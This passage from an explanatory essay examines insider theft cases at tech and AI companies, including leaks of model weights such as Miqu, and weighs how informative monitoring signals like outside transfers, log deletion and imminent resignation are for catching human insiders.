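In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system in late July, days before he resigned, and tried to hide it by renaming files and deleting logs. xAI said it discovered the copying in August when it reviewed security logs. In early September, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the employer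 while a case proceeds and doesn't decide whether the accusation is true.

If xAI's dates are right, it found the copying within about three weeks, far sooner than Google found Ding's. Li had already resigned by then, so the logs helped xAI sue him but did not stop the transfer.

In October 2026, OpenAI accused a former employee in a court filing, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*. The unnamed man had come from Apple and stayed for six months. OpenAI alleges that he sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on his last day, 2 June, and that he presented the device's plans to senior people at Apple.

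Apple denies this. It told Reuters that it had found no evidence for the claims, and its lawyers wrote that there were no OpenAI files on Apple's servers and that the phone numbers OpenAI had named didn't match the employee's work number. The filing came during another lawsuit, which Apple had brought against OpenAI in July over hardware secrets that former Apple staff had allegedly taken. OpenAI disputes that account. Both companies have an interest in how people read these records, so outsiders should be slow to count either accusation as a known theft.

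### Leaks of model weights

The known cases closest to an insider theft of weights began outside the company that made the model. Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta had intended to share the weights with many people, so its own logs would have recorded only approved downloads. Nobody has publicly established who posted the files.

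The second leak matches the invented session better. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The files were quantised, meaning they stored each weight in fewer bits. At five bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 44 gigabytes instead of 140.

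This person was an insider at the customer, so Mistral could have monitored every session of its own researchers without seeing the leak. Mensch also said that the copy was watermarked, meaning it contained a hidden mark that could help identify it. Such a mark can help show which copy leaked, even after the file's name, format and size have all changed. It can't show why someone copied the file or, if several people shared the same copy, which of them leaked it.

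### How often innocent people do the same

Investigators in these cases relied on a fairly short list of signals. The value of these signals depends on how rarely honest people show them, and no court had any reason to measure that.

All the employees allegedly moved files to a personal device, a personal account or an outside server. This is weak evidence of theft for ordinary documents, because people often send themselves notes and slides. It should be much stronger for weights, because debugging, unlike the task in MITRE's experiment, rarely requires an outside transfer. If 80% of thefts include such a transfer and one innocent session in 100 also sends some document outside, the likelihood ratio is 80. If only one innocent session in 100,000 sends weights outside without approval, the ratio is 80,000. The second rate is invented, but a lab could measure its own and lower it by giving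 people an approved way to share models with partners.

Signs of concealment, such as the wiped laptop and the deleted command history, did much to change how people saw the downloads. But honest staff also reinstall operating systems and delete passwords and personal files before they return a machine, so the timing of a deletion matters more than the deletion itself. On 29 December 2023, Ding repeatedly failed to log in at the office after Google had suspended his access, and about half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDF files from his work laptop. Few honest employees would respond to a suspended account that way, although a frightened one might. Lies to an investigator are stronger evidence, but they don't appear in a session record.

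**Departure.** The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University collects real insider cases. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley and colleagues) reports that by 2011 the programme had collected more than 550, of which more than 80 involved the theft of intellectual property. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie) found that many of the thieves had acted within 30 days of leaving, and recommends watching people more closely during their last 30 days.

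A rough calculation shows why an upcoming departure is an attractive signal. If 10% of a lab's researchers leave each year, about 0.8% of all sessions fall in somebody's last 30 days. If half of thefts also fall in that window, the likelihood ratio is about 60. But honest researchers who are leaving hand over projects, copy files to colleagues and clear their storage, so a resignation can set off several signals at once, as a cluster move does. A lab would do better to compare people who are leaving with people who have already left.

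A 30-day window would also have missed most of the copying in the two Google cases. Levandowski made the big download 47 days before he resigned, though he exported the document he later pleaded guilty to stealing only 16 days before. Ding began uploading 19 months before he resigned and had finished most of it eight months before. Google could reconstruct what Ding had done only because it still had the logs, so a lab that wants to review someone's past activity when they resign needs to keep its logs for years.

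**Ties to a rival** helped prosecutors show a motive, but many honest people have them too. More than a dozen engineers left Waymo for Uber, and researchers often move between AI labs. If, say, 90% of thieves who leave and 60% of honest leavers go to a competitor, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A specific promise, such as Ding's offer to reproduce Google's system, is far more informative than the name of the next employer. Companies also tend to learn of these ties late, and could learn of them sooner only by monitoring their staff's private conversations, which would itself do harm.

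**Mismatch with duties.** A mismatch with his duties was the only odd thing about Levandowski's download that his colleagues could see at once, and Zbrozek found an innocent explanation for it within a few lines. The signal is worth checking, but it would have pointed towards innocence in two other cases, because Ding was reading about the chips he worked on and Aleynikov had worked on the code he took.

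### Studying only the people who were caught

These cases tend to overstate the strength of the signals, because they include only people whom somebody noticed and had enough evidence to accuse. Suppose there are 100 thieves and half of them delete their logs. If deletion attracts attention, a company might catch 40% of those who delete (20 people) and 4% of those who don't (two people). Someone who studied those 22 cases would conclude that 91% of thieves delete their logs, when the true figure is 50%.

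The error can also go in the opposite direction, because some people may hide their tracks so well that no company finds them and their methods never reach a case file. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it still took an outside tip to expose him. A more organised thief's activity might look quite different in the logs.

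CERT's finding about resignations has a similar weakness. Companies often examine the accounts of people who have just left for a competitor, but seldom those of people who stay, so they will find more thefts near resignations even if thefts are spread evenly over a career. Waymo looked at Levandowski, Kshirsagar and Raduta because they had left. Nobody would have had a reason to investigate an engineer who made the same full checkout, kept a copy and stayed at the company.

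Case files also don't show how often innocent employees do the same things. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a lab would need to know how many honest engineers attached a storage device or reformatted a laptop within a week of a full checkout. Google probably had the logs to count them, but the court's account of the evidence doesn't include the count. Without it, the sequence is persuasive mainly because it is hard to think of an honest reason for it, which depends as much on the imagination of the person judging as on what Levandowski did.

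### What suspicion does to colleagues

Much of the decisive evidence came from other people. Droz remembered what Levandowski had told him, the intern explained the badge, and an unknown person told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Colleagues also know which actions are normal, and an investigator who doesn't ask them may mistake a normal full checkout for theft.

Colleagues may stop being helpful once they feel that they are under suspicion themselves. Zbrozek told Waymo's lawyers that their investigation "has a chilling effect on being a hardware engineer". He had made full checkouts too, and if one could count against Levandowski, it could count against him. In a lab, researchers who hear that somebody got into trouble over a layer dump might avoid making one when a training run fails, which would slow honest debugging, or do the work somewhere with less logging, which would leave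 investigators with a worse record.

Zbrozek's evidence also changed. At the 2018 trial, he testified that the server held all the electronics for a self-driving car and that "clearly there's a lot of value there". He explained that he didn't really know what a trade secret was. Uber's side revealed that one of Waymo's lawyers had told him, the day before Waymo sued, that Google wanted him to say everything on the server was confidential. He may have learned more by the trial, but a jury could reasonably wonder which answer to believe.

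A lab can avoid some of this by asking neutral questions early. Before anyone names a suspect, an investigator could ask several people on the team how often they copy a whole checkpoint to that storage area and why, and write down the answers. If most of them did it last month, the 21:05 copy needs no more explanation than theirs did. If none of them ever has, the investigator should ask the researcher the same question, just as neutrally, before anyone treats her as a thief.
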